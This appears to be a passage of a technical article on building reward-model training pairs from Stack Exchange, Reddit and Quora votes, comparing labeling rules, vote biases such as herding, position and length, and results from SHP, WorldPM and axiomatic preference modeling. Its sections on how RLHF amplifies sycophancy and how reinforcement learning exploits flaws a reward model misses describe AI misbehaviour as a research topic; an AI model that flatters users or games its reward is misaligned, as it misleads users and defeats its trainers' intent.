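- The post consists of text rather than a link, dates from before 2023, has no edits and is not marked as adult content.
- The post has a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2. Reddit scores start at 1, so a score of 2 means one more upvote than downvotes.
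- Neither comment comes from a moderator, a deleted account or the person who wrote the post.

The choice of subreddits was also narrower than Anthropic's. Each had at least 100,000 subscribers, and its posts had to ask a question or request something. The team also wanted subreddits where people valued answers for being helpful and where the answers had some objective basis, so it favored askscience over subreddits about personal experience. AskEngineers supplied the most pairs, 62,888, and AskSocialScience the fewest, 3,041. Only four of the 18 subreddits were also on Anthropic's list.

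In one SHP record from a cooking board, a person with about ten pounds of raspberries asks how to separate them into individual seeds. One comment suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and the other explains that raspberry stains fade within weeks. Each record also contains both comments' scores and posting times, and the ratio between the scores. A developer can use the ratio to select only the pairs with a clear winner, which the better-or-worse label alone wouldn't allow. ELI5, an earlier dataset of Reddit questions and answers, included comments and scores but not the posting times needed to apply Stanford's rule.

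SHP can take many pairs from one post, while Anthropic's Stack Exchange rule sampled two answers per question. The Stanford team used at most 50 comments per post, but these can still form up to 1,225 pairs. The same comment then appears in many pairs, and a network may memorize that the comment usually wins instead of learning why. The team therefore advises developers to train on the data for fewer passes and to limit the number of pairs from each post. In one experiment, it used no more than five pairs per post. It also split the data so that no post appears in both the training and test sets.

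A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, draws on Stack Exchange as well as Reddit. It has 4.8 million pairs in 129 subject areas (70 from Reddit and 59 from Stack Exchange) and accounts for timing in the same way.

### WorldPM's count of net votes

In *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team used a much simpler rule for its large experiment. The team took each answer's net votes and counted acceptance by the asker as one more upvote. It then sampled two answers to the same question with different totals and labeled the one with the higher total as better, even if it led by only one vote. The rule involved no rounding and no condition on timing.

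They gathered as much of Stack Exchange as they could, about 15 million pairs or 30 billion tokens, which is about 2,000 tokens per pair. Most of the content comes from Stack Overflow, the network's programming site, and from its mathematics site. The rest comes from more than 170 other sections, each with relatively few questions.

WorldPM has over two and a half times as many Stack Exchange pairs as Anthropic's set. Part of the difference probably comes from Anthropic's rounding, since answers with 11 and 21 votes tie under its rule but form a pair under WorldPM's. WorldPM's four additional years of questions presumably added pairs too.

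Wang and colleagues considered stricter rules before choosing this one. They tested whether pairs with a larger vote gap made better training data and saw no reason to require one. They also tried removing pairs whose label didn't match an existing reward model's scores. This helped with pairs from Quora, another question-and-answer site, but brought only modest gains on Stack Exchange. They also rejected this filtering on principle, because a new model trained only on pairs that match the existing model's scores would tend to reproduce those scores instead of learning from the voters.

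That argument depends on what a developer wants from the votes. When voters disagree with a reward model, they may have noticed something the model missed, or they may have chosen the worse answer for some unrelated reason. Keeping every pair preserves both kinds of disagreement. Stanford's timing rule targets one source of error without relying on another model, but it also discards many correct labels.

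### One question under three rules

Suppose someone asks a programming question on a Stack Exchange site. Answer B appears first and reaches 20 net votes. Answer A appears later and reaches 15, and the asker accepts it. The three rules give three different results:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | log2(16) = 4, plus 1 for acceptance: 5 | log2(21) = 4.39, rounded: 4 | A is better |
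| WorldPM | 15 + 1 = 16 | 20 | B is better |
| SHP's timing rule | 15 votes, posted later | 20 votes, posted earlier | No pair |

Anthropic's rule gives the asker's opinion more weight than WorldPM's does. Under WorldPM's rule, acceptance counts as one reader's vote, which is too little to close a gap of five. Under Anthropic's, acceptance raises A by a whole band, so B would need at least 45 votes to be labeled better. Acceptance may deserve the extra weight because the asker knows the problem best and may have tried the answer. But the asker is only one person and may have accepted the first thing that worked. There are many more later readers, though they often have a slightly different problem.

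If the asker had accepted neither answer in this example, A and B would tie under Anthropic's rule, because 15 and 20 votes fall in the same band, but WorldPM's rule would still label B better. If the asker had accepted A and A had 19 votes, Anthropic's rule would label A better, but the two would tie at 20 under WorldPM's. SHP's rule would exclude the pair in both cases, because the earlier answer would still have more votes.

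If A rises to 25 votes, however, all three rules label it better, because it has more votes than an answer posted earlier and the asker also accepted it. The rules therefore give different labels mainly when acceptance, votes and timing favor different answers. A developer who wanted only the safest labels could keep just the pairs that all three rules label the same way, but the dataset would be smaller and its comparisons easier.

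The label also depends on the site. If the same two texts were Reddit comments with 15 and 20 upvotes, Anthropic's Reddit rule would label B better, because Reddit has no accepted answers and the rule compares unrounded vote totals. SHP would again leave the pair out.

### Why many questions yield no pair

Vote data is plentiful, but much of it can't be used because a question needs at least two answers with different vote totals to yield a pair. Wang and colleagues found that questions in the Stack Exchange data typically had fewer than six answers and answers typically had fewer than 10 upvotes, though a small number of each had far more. Most questions had only one answer and many answers had no upvotes, so the researchers had to remove a significant portion of the data.

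Each rule also drops different questions. If a question has two unaccepted answers with 8 and 6 votes, WorldPM's rule makes a pair from them, but Anthropic's doesn't because both answers score 3. SHP's rule makes a pair only if the answer with 8 votes came later. Two answers with no votes don't form a pair under any of the three rules, although acceptance can break the tie under Anthropic's and WorldPM's.

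Popular topics are likely to be overrepresented among the questions that remain, because each question needed answers from at least two people and enough readers to separate those answers by votes. An obscure question with one excellent answer contributes nothing, and neither does one with two good answers that readers liked equally. SHP leans further towards popular material because of how the team found its posts. Reddit made it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit, so the team started from those and searched for the 25 posts most similar to each. This produced at most 7,500 posts per subreddit.

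Pairs also leave out answers that moderators have removed. Wang and colleagues found relatively few extremely short answers on Stack Exchange and suspected that strict moderation had filtered out those with little information. A reward model trained on this data therefore gets few examples of really poor answers. Most of the losing answers are ones that moderators allowed but voters liked less. In Anthropic's mixture, the Wikipedia pairs partly make up for this because they include vandalism, which a moderated forum would remove.

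### Permission to use the posts

Posts still have owners after they are made public. Askell and colleagues used bulk copies, including a Stack Exchange data dump on the Internet Archive and a Reddit archive from the Pushshift project. The Stanford team collected its posts directly from Reddit and published an unusually detailed account of its legal position, last updated in March 2023.

According to that account, Stanford followed the terms for Reddit's programming interface but had no written agreement or direct contact with the company. Under those terms, users owned their posts, and Reddit granted a non-exclusive, non-transferable, non-sublicensable and revocable license to copy and display them. This license is an awkward basis for a public dataset because people who download the data don't automatically receive the team's permission to use it. The license was also revocable, so a developer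 who wants to collect new votes today may not have the permission that Stanford had in 2023.

The Stanford team pointed out that Facebook's AI research group had released ELI5, another Reddit dataset, without a license in 2019, and that as far as the team knew, the Pushshift archive had none either. Anthropic had not released its Reddit pairs at that point. The team reserved the right to change SHP and its license at any time, and took no responsibility for what others did with the data.

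## How well does a vote reflect the quality of an answer?

Researchers can test how well votes reflect quality by asking people which of two answers is better and comparing their choices with the votes. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) did this at Microsoft in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, using 134 pairs from Stack Exchange. Each pair contained the most upvoted answer to a question and the worst one. Paid judges preferred the most upvoted answer 79.1% of the time.

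These pairs were about as far apart in votes as possible, so agreement on ordinary training pairs is probably lower. But the judges also made mistakes. They preferred the top-voted answer to one written for a different, related question only 73.9% of the time, and to a ChatGPT answer with planted errors only 61.0% of the time. GPT-4 chose the top-voted answer in 93.1% and 87.2% of those pairs, respectively, and in 94.0% of the original pairs. The 79.1% agreement may therefore understate how well votes track quality.

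How much a wrong label harms a reward model depends on what caused the error. The model's input includes only the text of the question and the answer, not the posting time, the position on the page or the earlier votes. If one of these determines which answer is labeled better, for reasons unrelated to the text, the error is effectively random for the model. The model then learns a smaller gap between the scores, but can still rank the answers correctly given enough pairs. If the error comes from a feature of the text, such as length or tone, the model can learn to score answers on that feature as if it were quality.

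*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this distinction for paid raters and argues that more data does not reliably remove a consistent bias. In its example, a bias raises the share of people choosing one response from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fitted those choices exactly would score that response about 0.12 higher than the other, instead of scoring them equally.

### Early answers get more readers

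Voters on Stack Overflow see the answers in order of votes, with the accepted one marked. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) lists both the order and the mark as sources of bias, because they affect which answers people read. The asker also sees the current votes before accepting an answer, so acceptance, which Anthropic's and WorldPM's rules both add to the votes, is not fully independent of them. Reddit has a similar feedback loop. According to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), it shows the top 200 comments, sorted by the ranking the reader has selected.

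The order in which answers appear has a large effect on which one people choose. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports an experiment in which moving an answer up one place could almost double its chance of being chosen, depending on how many answers were visible. When the order was random, people favored the first answers in a list of eight but the last answer in a list of two. The paper concludes that position, rather than quality, is a major factor in an answer's popularity.

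*The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) found a similar pattern in five years of activity on 250 Stack Exchange communities. Voters and askers both seemed to rely on rules of thumb, especially when a question had many answers, and askers did so more than voters. This is a concern for training data because questions with many answers can supply the most pairs.

Stanford's timing rule deals with exposure by dropping any pair whose score gap could be explained by one answer's head start. Other researchers have tried to correct the votes instead. The Chinese Voting Process, a statistical model from 2016, weights each vote using the order in which votes arrived. It corrects for herding, the tendency to follow earlier votes, but not for position. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) proposes a method that corrects for both. Corrections based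 on the voting sequence can't be applied to a dataset that stores only final totals.

### One early upvote can attract more

A comment may have many upvotes because it is good, or partly because its early upvotes attracted more. Vote totals can't separate these explanations, so Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), ran a randomized experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 new comments an artificial upvote and others an artificial downvote, and left the rest alone.

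According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than an untreated comment. These comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but extra upvotes from people who apparently wanted to correct them canceled these out.

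Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the team found little evidence that the artificial votes had attracted different kinds of voters. The same groups of users cast a larger share of upvotes after seeing a positive rating, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

The average 25% gain from an early upvote is large enough to change labels. Suppose two equally good comments would each have finished with 20 votes, but one got an early upvote and finished with 25. WorldPM's rule would label that comment as better, while a rule requiring twice as many votes would discard the pair. However, real early leads are often larger than one vote, so herding could raise scores by more than 25%.

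Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics, IT, general news or "fun". It may therefore be less of a problem on technical Stack Exchange sites, although a comment on IT news is quite different from an answer to a programming question.

Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* describes an earlier experiment on herding in an artificial music market. The researchers measured a song's quality by its success among listeners who chose independently. When listeners could see what others had chosen, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other outcome was possible. If herding affects votes on answers in the same way, the votes still separate very good answers from very bad ones but are much less reliable for those in the middle.

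### Voters are a particular group with particular tastes

Nobody selects voters to represent the people who will use an assistant. Stack Exchange members need a certain reputation to vote, and *The Myopia of Crowds* suggests that voters may therefore be more proficient than askers. Their proficiency probably helps them recognize a correct answer, but a beginner who needs a simpler explanation may be unable to vote.

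A reward model learns the preferences of whoever gave the feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves this for agreement with the user's views. If raters comparing two responses tend to prefer the one that agrees with the user, the learned reward favors agreement, and reinforcement learning can then amplify the tendency. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can fit the data perfectly, so collecting more judgments of the same kind would not remove the bias. The same reasoning should apply to a subreddit whose members upvote what they already believe.

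Tastes also differ between communities. Stanford advises SHP users to train and test on related subreddits, because a model trained on votes from a cooking subreddit will predict votes on a car-repair subreddit poorly.

*ComPO* (2024) uses these differences as information instead of removing them as noise. Its dataset, ComPRed, contains preferences from Reddit communities in five domains. During preference training, the language model learns which community preferred each response. Human and language-model judges preferred its responses to those of models trained without this information. In examples where the human judges were unanimous, the model had matched the community's tone, while the baseline gave a generic and unhelpful answer. A developer who wants one assistant for everybody cannot use this method directly, because most users don't belong to a known subreddit.

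### Longer answers get slightly more votes

Wang and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between the length of a Stack Exchange answer and its upvotes. They thought this was natural because a long answer usually takes more effort and may be better as a result. Removing the effect of length completely would therefore also remove some information about quality.

A long answer can still get fewer votes than a short one. In one of WorldPM's training pairs, a user of the physics site asks whether a planet that doesn't rotate could have gravity. A short answer with 4 upvotes says yes, because everything with mass has gravity. A much longer answer with no upvotes discusses tidal locking, Pluto's moon and a book by Isaac Asimov before it gets to the question about gravity.

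Uneven style is also a problem in data collected for training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a Skywork dataset that four reward models had trained on. Some stylistic features appeared at different rates in the chosen and rejected responses, so the models could use style as a shortcut. A reward model trained on votes at first relies on length more than the voters did, though this fades with further training.

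### When upvotes alone produced the wrong ranking

Rosset and colleagues also trained a reward model on upvotes alone, and it gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. It scored human answers to other questions higher than some ChatGPT answers that were based on relevant evidence. In a separate check on 556 Stack Exchange questions, judges preferred ChatGPT's answer over the most upvoted human answer 57% of the time.

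Rosset and colleagues suggested three causes: AI answers differ in style from forum answers, upvotes are noisy, and answers on Stack Exchange are rarely off topic. A network trained only on on-topic answers doesn't have to learn to penalize off-topic ones.

Their remedy was to keep the upvote pairs and add new ones, each built so that one answer should be better for a known reason. They called these reasons axioms:

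| Axiom | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Usefulness | The answer with more upvotes | An answer to the same question with fewer |
| 1. Relevance | Any answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
| 2. Groundedness | A ChatGPT answer written with relevant web pages | A ChatGPT answer written without them |
| 3. Truthfulness | A ChatGPT answer | A version with false but believable claims |
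| 4. Relevant evidence | A ChatGPT answer based on relevant passages | One based on irrelevant passages |
| 5. Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two most upvoted answers | An answer with fewer upvotes than either |

Axiom 1 uses votes to select off-topic answers. For each of 905,000 questions, the team found 10 related questions and sampled about 40 of their answers in proportion to upvotes. These off-topic answers were often well written and popular, so the network couldn't reject them for being short or badly written and had to check whether they answered the question.

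For axiom 3, ChatGPT broke an answer into claims, corrupted each one and put the answer back together. Axiom 5 assumes that two good answers by different people contain different information. Judges preferred a combined answer to the most upvoted one 80.3% of the time.

The team tested each type of pair on human judges and removed any type whose supposedly better answer won less than 70% of the time. They removed the basic comparison for axiom 2 because ChatGPT's answers written with web pages beat those written without them only 57.4% of the time. ChatGPT apparently already knew enough to answer most of these questions. The team kept two other types linked to axiom 2, in which a ChatGPT answer written with web pages beat either a badly rated human answer or an off-topic one.

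The training used a different loss from the Bradley–Terry one. The loss for a pair is zero once the better answer leads by a required margin, and below that margin it equals the shortfall:

> loss = max(0, margin − (r_good − r_bad))

For upvote pairs, the margin is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two vote totals. An answer with 100 upvotes has to score 1 point higher than one with 10, while an answer with 20 has to score only 0.3 higher. Pairs with AI-written answers have no vote totals, so their margin is fixed at 0.25.

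Rosset and colleagues then trained small networks of 220 million parameters, each on a different combination of axioms and for the same number of steps. They tested the networks on pairs of AI-written answers to 500 difficult research questions, with at least three human judges per pair. In a second test, the networks ranked Stack Exchange answers mixed with about 40 off-topic ones. The ranking score is 100 if the most upvoted answer always comes first, 50 if it always comes second, and so on.

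| Training pairs | Agreement with judges on AI answers | Ranking score on Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 38.3% | 31.2 |
| Axioms 0 and 1 | 34.2% | 64.3 |
| Axioms 0 to 2 | 56.5% | 65.5 |
| Axioms 0 to 4 | 65.9% | 65.8 |
| Axioms 0 to 5 | 66.8% | 64.6 |
| GPT-4, without this training | 65.4% | 45.5 |

The upvote-only model reached 38.3% agreement, considerably worse than chance. Something in the better AI answers, probably their style, consistently lowered their scores. Random errors in the votes can't explain a result below 50%, because they would only pull agreement towards 50%.

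Adding off-topic answers fixed most of the ranking problem but did not improve agreement on AI answers. That agreement improved only after the team added pairs in which AI-written answers won, so part of the gain may come simply from learning that ChatGPT's style is acceptable. A separate test on pairs of answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web, supports this more cautious view. The upvote-only model agreed with people 51.1% of the time and the model with all the axioms 58.1%, but always choosing the longer answer gave 56.7%.

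Votes may still be useful for judging AI writing despite this failure. WorldPM's 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on Stack Exchange votes, agreed with people on 62.8% of pairs of AI responses from Chatbot Arena. Rosset's upvote-only network was about 30 times smaller, and the team did not report a larger one trained on upvotes alone. Size may not fully explain the difference, though, because a public 7-billion-parameter reward model for StackLLaMA, also trained on Stack Exchange, scored only 56.1% on the WebGPT pairs.

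### Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora compared

To choose a source for their main experiment, Wang and colleagues took 800,000 pairs from each site and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each set. For comparison, they also tested ArmoRM, an existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Training source | Human votes (PPE) | Checkable answers (PPE) | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
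|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange did best of the three sites on every test, but the order of Reddit and Quora depends on the test. Reddit scored 8 points higher than Quora on RewardBench, but 5 points lower on human votes and almost 7 lower on RMB. The experiment doesn't show why Stack Exchange did better, because its moderation, voters and kinds of questions all differ from those of the other sites.

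A model trained on the mathematics site did about as well as one trained on Stack Exchange as a whole, even though most of the test questions had nothing to do with mathematics. Wang and colleagues also trained models on Stack Overflow alone and on all the smaller sites together, and found no large differences. Sampling more questions from Stack Overflow's rare topics, to make the data more varied, didn't help either. They concluded that preferences transfer across subjects and that users of one forum network judge answers consistently.

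ComPO's results and Stanford's advice about related subreddits seem to conflict with this because the studies measured different things. WorldPM tested whether a model can recognize a generally better AI response. Clear reasoning, relevance and accuracy make a response better on any subject, and people upvote them on a mathematics site too. Stanford's advice is about predicting what one subreddit will upvote, which also depends on its users' tastes. Stack Exchange sites share a format and voting system, while subreddits can have very different purposes.

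### Does a larger lead give a better label?

If herding and exposure often decide close contests, training only on clear wins should help. The Stanford team found that it did when they fine-tuned FLAN-T5-xl, a Google model with about 3 billion parameters, on votes from Reddit's askculinary board. Keeping only pairs in which the higher-scored comment had at least twice the other's score improved accuracy, mainly on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5.

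WorldPM's results look quite different. Wang and colleagues sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes and trained a model on each group:

| Vote difference | Human votes (PPE) | Checkable answers (PPE) | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 76.1 | 85.5 | 73.2 |
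| 11 or more | 62.5 | 60.5 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 71.1 |

They described the groups as performing similarly. The averages over the five tests were similar, all between 70.3 and 71.3, but some tests showed larger differences. Reward models trained on the closest pairs scored 4 to 6 points lower than the others on RewardBench and 2 to 4 points higher on RM-Bench.

Much of the apparent conflict with Stanford's result may come from how the two teams measured a lead. Stanford used the ratio between scores and WorldPM used the difference, so WorldPM's experiment did not test Stanford's rule. A win by 2 votes to 1 and a win by 41 to 40 both fall in WorldPM's smallest group, but only the first meets Stanford's requirement. A win by 31 to 20 falls in the largest group but does not meet the requirement. Most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than 10 upvotes, so the group with the smallest differences probably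 includes many pairs with a high ratio.

The tests also differed. Stanford measured how well a model predicted more votes of the same kind, while WorldPM measured how well it judged AI-written responses on other subjects. Stanford's filtered run also used at most five pairs per post, so the ratio may not explain all of the improvement. Random errors do more damage in a small dataset because there are fewer pairs to average them out. The largest SHP board has fewer than 63,000 pairs, while Stack Exchange has millions.

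Differences in the model and the site may also have contributed, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Sorting Stack Exchange pairs by ratio and repeating WorldPM's tests would be a useful start. For now, the evidence supports a ratio filter for a small dataset from one Reddit board, but not for millions of Stack Exchange pairs. As a compromise, Rosset and colleagues removed questions where no answer had at least 30% more upvotes than another, then used the ratio to set the margin instead of discarding every narrow win.

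### Filtering votes with an existing reward model

Wang and colleagues at first suspected that forum votes were very noisy, so they removed the pairs where a 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model disagreed with the votes. For Quora, this raised accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench and from 60.9% to 74.4% on RM-Bench. For Stack Exchange, accuracy rose only from 84.4% to 84.9% and from 72.5% to 73.5%.

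After filtering, Quora and Stack Exchange data performed nearly equally on most of the tests. This suggests that Quora's votes had disagreed with the reward model far more often, or in more harmful ways. Wang and colleagues' explanation, that Stack Exchange has stricter quality control, would account for the difference. In a larger trial with 2 million Stack Exchange pairs, they required two strong reward models to agree with the votes. RewardBench accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.7%, while accuracy on checkable answers rose from 63.2% to 65.5%.

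Wang and colleagues also trained models on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs. On RewardBench, these models chose the right response only 16% to 20% of the time, so reversing their choices would have made them about as accurate as models trained on the pairs that passed. They took this as evidence that the discarded votes reflected real preferences in the opposite direction, and argued against treating the votes as noise.

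The result doesn't settle that question, because real disagreement and pure noise would both produce the reversal that Wang and colleagues saw. Even if every vote were random, the discarded pairs would still be those where the vote contradicted the reward model, so a network trained on them would learn the reverse of the model's judgments. Filtering out the disputed Stack Exchange pairs helped only slightly. That is better evidence for keeping them, since it shows that they did little harm in practice.

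A developer can also give each pair a weight instead of either keeping or discarding it. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies this approach to reward models trained on noisy preference data from a mix of sources. With votes, a developer could give disputed pairs less weight.

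## What does a reward model learn from votes alone?

The largest experiment on this question is WorldPM, in which Wang and colleagues trained reward models on Stack Exchange votes before using any human comparisons. They started from Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 15 million pairs, using each pair once, in 1,536 updates of 10,000 pairs. At intervals, they tested the models on other kinds of questions, with responses mostly written by AI.

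Askell and colleagues had used votes to make later training more efficient. Wang and colleagues also wanted to know whether learning from votes follows a scaling law, as ordinary language modeling does. In language modeling, the loss falls as a power law:

> loss = A × D^(−b)

Here D is the amount of training data, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. Each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor, so going from 7 million pairs to 14 million cuts the loss by the same proportion as going from 1 million to 2 million. A similar formula applies to the number of parameters. Where a power law holds, a developer can use small runs to estimate the loss of a larger one.

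### Flaws, correct answers and opinions

Three of the 12 main test sets contain planted flaws. In one, from RM-Bench, the bad chat responses contain inserted factual errors. In the other two, OffsetBias and LLMBar, the bad responses look good but contain mistakes, drift off topic or leave something out. Six more have answers that a program or an answer key can check. Two of these cover code, two cover knowledge, one covers mathematics and one covers following instructions. The last three record opinions: votes from Chatbot Arena, trained annotators' ratings from HelpSteer2, and GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness from RMB.

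With more training pairs, the loss changed as follows:

| Type of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Falls as a power law | Falls as a power law | Falls as a power law |
| Correct answers | No improvement on any of the six | Falls slightly on two, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
| Opinions | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

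Reinforcement learning tends to exploit flaws that a reward model misses, so the results on planted flaws matter. WorldPM reached about 90% accuracy on two tests of such flaws, OffsetBias and the RM-Bench chat test. Rosset and colleagues' much smaller network, trained only on upvotes, had ranked off-topic answers badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models miss such flaws partly because they are trained on too little data.

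On questions with correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly at judging short Python programs and instruction following. Its loss rose on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the harder of the two code tests. A plausible reason is that votes can teach a model to favor correct answers only if it already has the knowledge to identify them. Wang and colleagues describe the 72-billion-parameter model's success as emergence, meaning an ability that appears only above a certain size. But they tested no sizes in between, so the improvement could have been gradual.

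They also had to remove Claude 3 Haiku's pairs from the Python test, because a reward model could do well on them just by preferring short answers. Each pair in this test has a right and a wrong program by the same AI model, and Haiku's right program was usually shorter. The correlation between length and correctness was −0.62 for Haiku, against −0.13 to 0.05 for the other three models.

### The drop at 12.6 million pairs

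During the largest model's training, the loss fell slowly and then dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs. The gradient, which measures how strongly a batch pushes the parameters to change, spiked at the same point and soon settled. No pair appeared twice in the training data, so the drop can't have come from memorizing repeated pairs.

Wang and colleagues call this drop a "moment of epiphany" and propose that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. This is a conjecture, because they report the drop in one run and did not examine what changed inside the network. An unusual stretch of data or unstable training could also have caused it, and a second run with the pairs in a different order would help distinguish these explanations. Scores on the Arena Hard benchmark had stopped improving by about 10 million pairs, so the drop did not bring a visible gain there.

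### Were the opinions just unreliable?

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why more votes did not help predict opinions. One is that some opinions are bad. In one Chatbot Arena pair, a user asks whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The voter preferred a response with a false proof that it must over one with a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13.

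WorldPM scored the counterexample 2.6 points higher, which corresponds to a 93% predicted chance that a person would prefer it. The test label follows the voter, who chose the other response, so this pair adds 2.67 to the total loss. A reward model that scored both responses equally would have added only 0.69. A better model can therefore have a higher loss on badly labeled pairs.

Random mistakes by voters can't be the whole explanation, though, because WorldPM's 7-billion-parameter model had not reached the accuracy limit those mistakes impose. Trained on 2 million Stack Exchange pairs, it agreed with Arena voters 63.1% of the time, compared with 66.4% for Athene-70B, an existing reward model. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter reward model was better than Athene on checkable answers (72.8% against 70.5%) but agreed with voters only 63.7% of the time, so a reward model that is better at recognizing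 correct answers is not necessarily better at predicting Arena votes.

### Correcting for style

The other reason is that WorldPM may weigh style differently from the judges. If the judges favor long, heavily formatted responses and WorldPM gives less weight to length and formatting, it will do worse on the test even if it evaluates content better.

To check this, Wang and colleagues adapted the style control used for Chatbot Arena's rankings. They measured the length of each response in tokens and counted its lists, headings and bold passages. For each of these four features, they calculated the relative difference between responses A and B, which they then normalized:

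> Z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

They added the four differences to the gap between the reward model's scores:

> R = α × (r_A − r_B) + β1 × Z1 + β2 × Z2 + β3 × Z3 + β4 × Z4

R replaces the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the team chose the values of α and β that best predicted the test labels.

Suppose response A has 600 tokens and response B has 200, so Z is 0.5 for length, and the reward model scores B higher by 0.3. If α and the β for length are both 1 and the responses have the same formatting, R is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, and the corrected prediction is A. This invented example skips the normalization. The correction adds the judges' preference for longer responses to every reward model's scores, so a model that doesn't favor length no longer loses points for that.

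In the comparison without style control, Wang and colleagues set every β to zero but still fitted α. Because α scales all the score gaps together, general overconfidence can't explain the differences they found.

Style control made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed guidelines and had their work checked. It made a large difference on Arena votes and GPT-4's judgments, and the difference grew with model size and training data. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models were hard to tell apart on opinions without style control, but with it the larger model was better, except on GPT-4's judgments, where it stayed slightly behind.

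### How the reliance on length faded

The team also checked how the models used length in held-out Stack Exchange pairs. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one, which means the model picked the longer answer in 43% of the second group. If longer answers won 60% of all pairs (an invented figure), the model would have picked the longer one about 66% of the time, more often than the voters did.

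With further training, accuracy on the first group stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so each doubling of the data added about the same amount. The model had quickly learned the pattern that fits most pairs, then spent most of its training learning the exceptions. To get the exceptions right without getting the others wrong, it had to rely on something other than length.

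Wang and colleagues also measured the correlation between length and the models' choices, which tended to fall as data and model size increased. Formatting influenced the choices less than length did throughout. On HelpSteer2, which has separate ratings for verbosity and complexity, the loss on both rose during training, as one would expect if length influenced the model less and less.

### The part that style does not explain

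Style control helps explain why the larger model seemed no better than the smaller one on opinions. It does not explain why more training data failed to help, because the results did not improve with more data even after the correction. This is clearest on HelpSteer2, where style hardly affected the results and the loss still did not fall as the number of training pairs grew. Wang and colleagues leave the question open. They suspect that forum votes conflict with these judgments in other ways too, and mention emotional and cultural preferences as influences they could not control for.

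A simpler explanation is that forum voters and users of AI assistants want different things. Wang and colleagues treat forum votes as evidence of a unified human preference, and smaller sets of judgments as partly distorted by the tastes of a few people. But in their own data, the voters' choices also correlated with length, though less strongly than the models' choices. A model that relies less on length therefore moves towards the taste of Stack Exchange voters rather than becoming neutral. If people like longer answers from an assistant than they do on a forum, a model that predicts forum votes better will be worse at predicting how length affects their opinions of an assistant's answers.

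*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, found that length carried more weight than any other feature it measured. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed response, while 7% asked for a shorter or more concise one. People who more often asked for shorter responses also gave length less weight in their ratings. This last result was exploratory, but it suggests that the taste for length is partly a real preference and not just careless judging.

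Tastes vary with the setting even among people rating AI responses. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared Arena votes with two other collections of human judgments, MultiPref and PRISM. Arena voters did not appear to favor politeness as the other judges did, and they did not clearly reward less harmful responses. The responses being judged also differed, with structured formatting a relevant difference in 71% of Arena comparisons but only 20% of those in PRISM, which concentrates on conversations about values.

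*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a similar split over responses that validate what the user says. Arena votes and Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons often rewarded them, but Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries, often penalized them. A reward model can't match all of these groups at once, however many forum votes it learns from.

Some differences may also be hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* compared models trained directly on human choices with models that could use only programs and written criteria. The written criteria missed 8% to 26% of the predictable preference in mathematics and 8% to 28% in software engineering, depending on the task. They missed the most when the preferences came from community votes, and the gap tended to grow with the number of judges. Training directly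 on votes can therefore pick up preferences that a checklist would miss, and a correction for length and three kinds of formatting may leave out much of the difference between groups' tastes.

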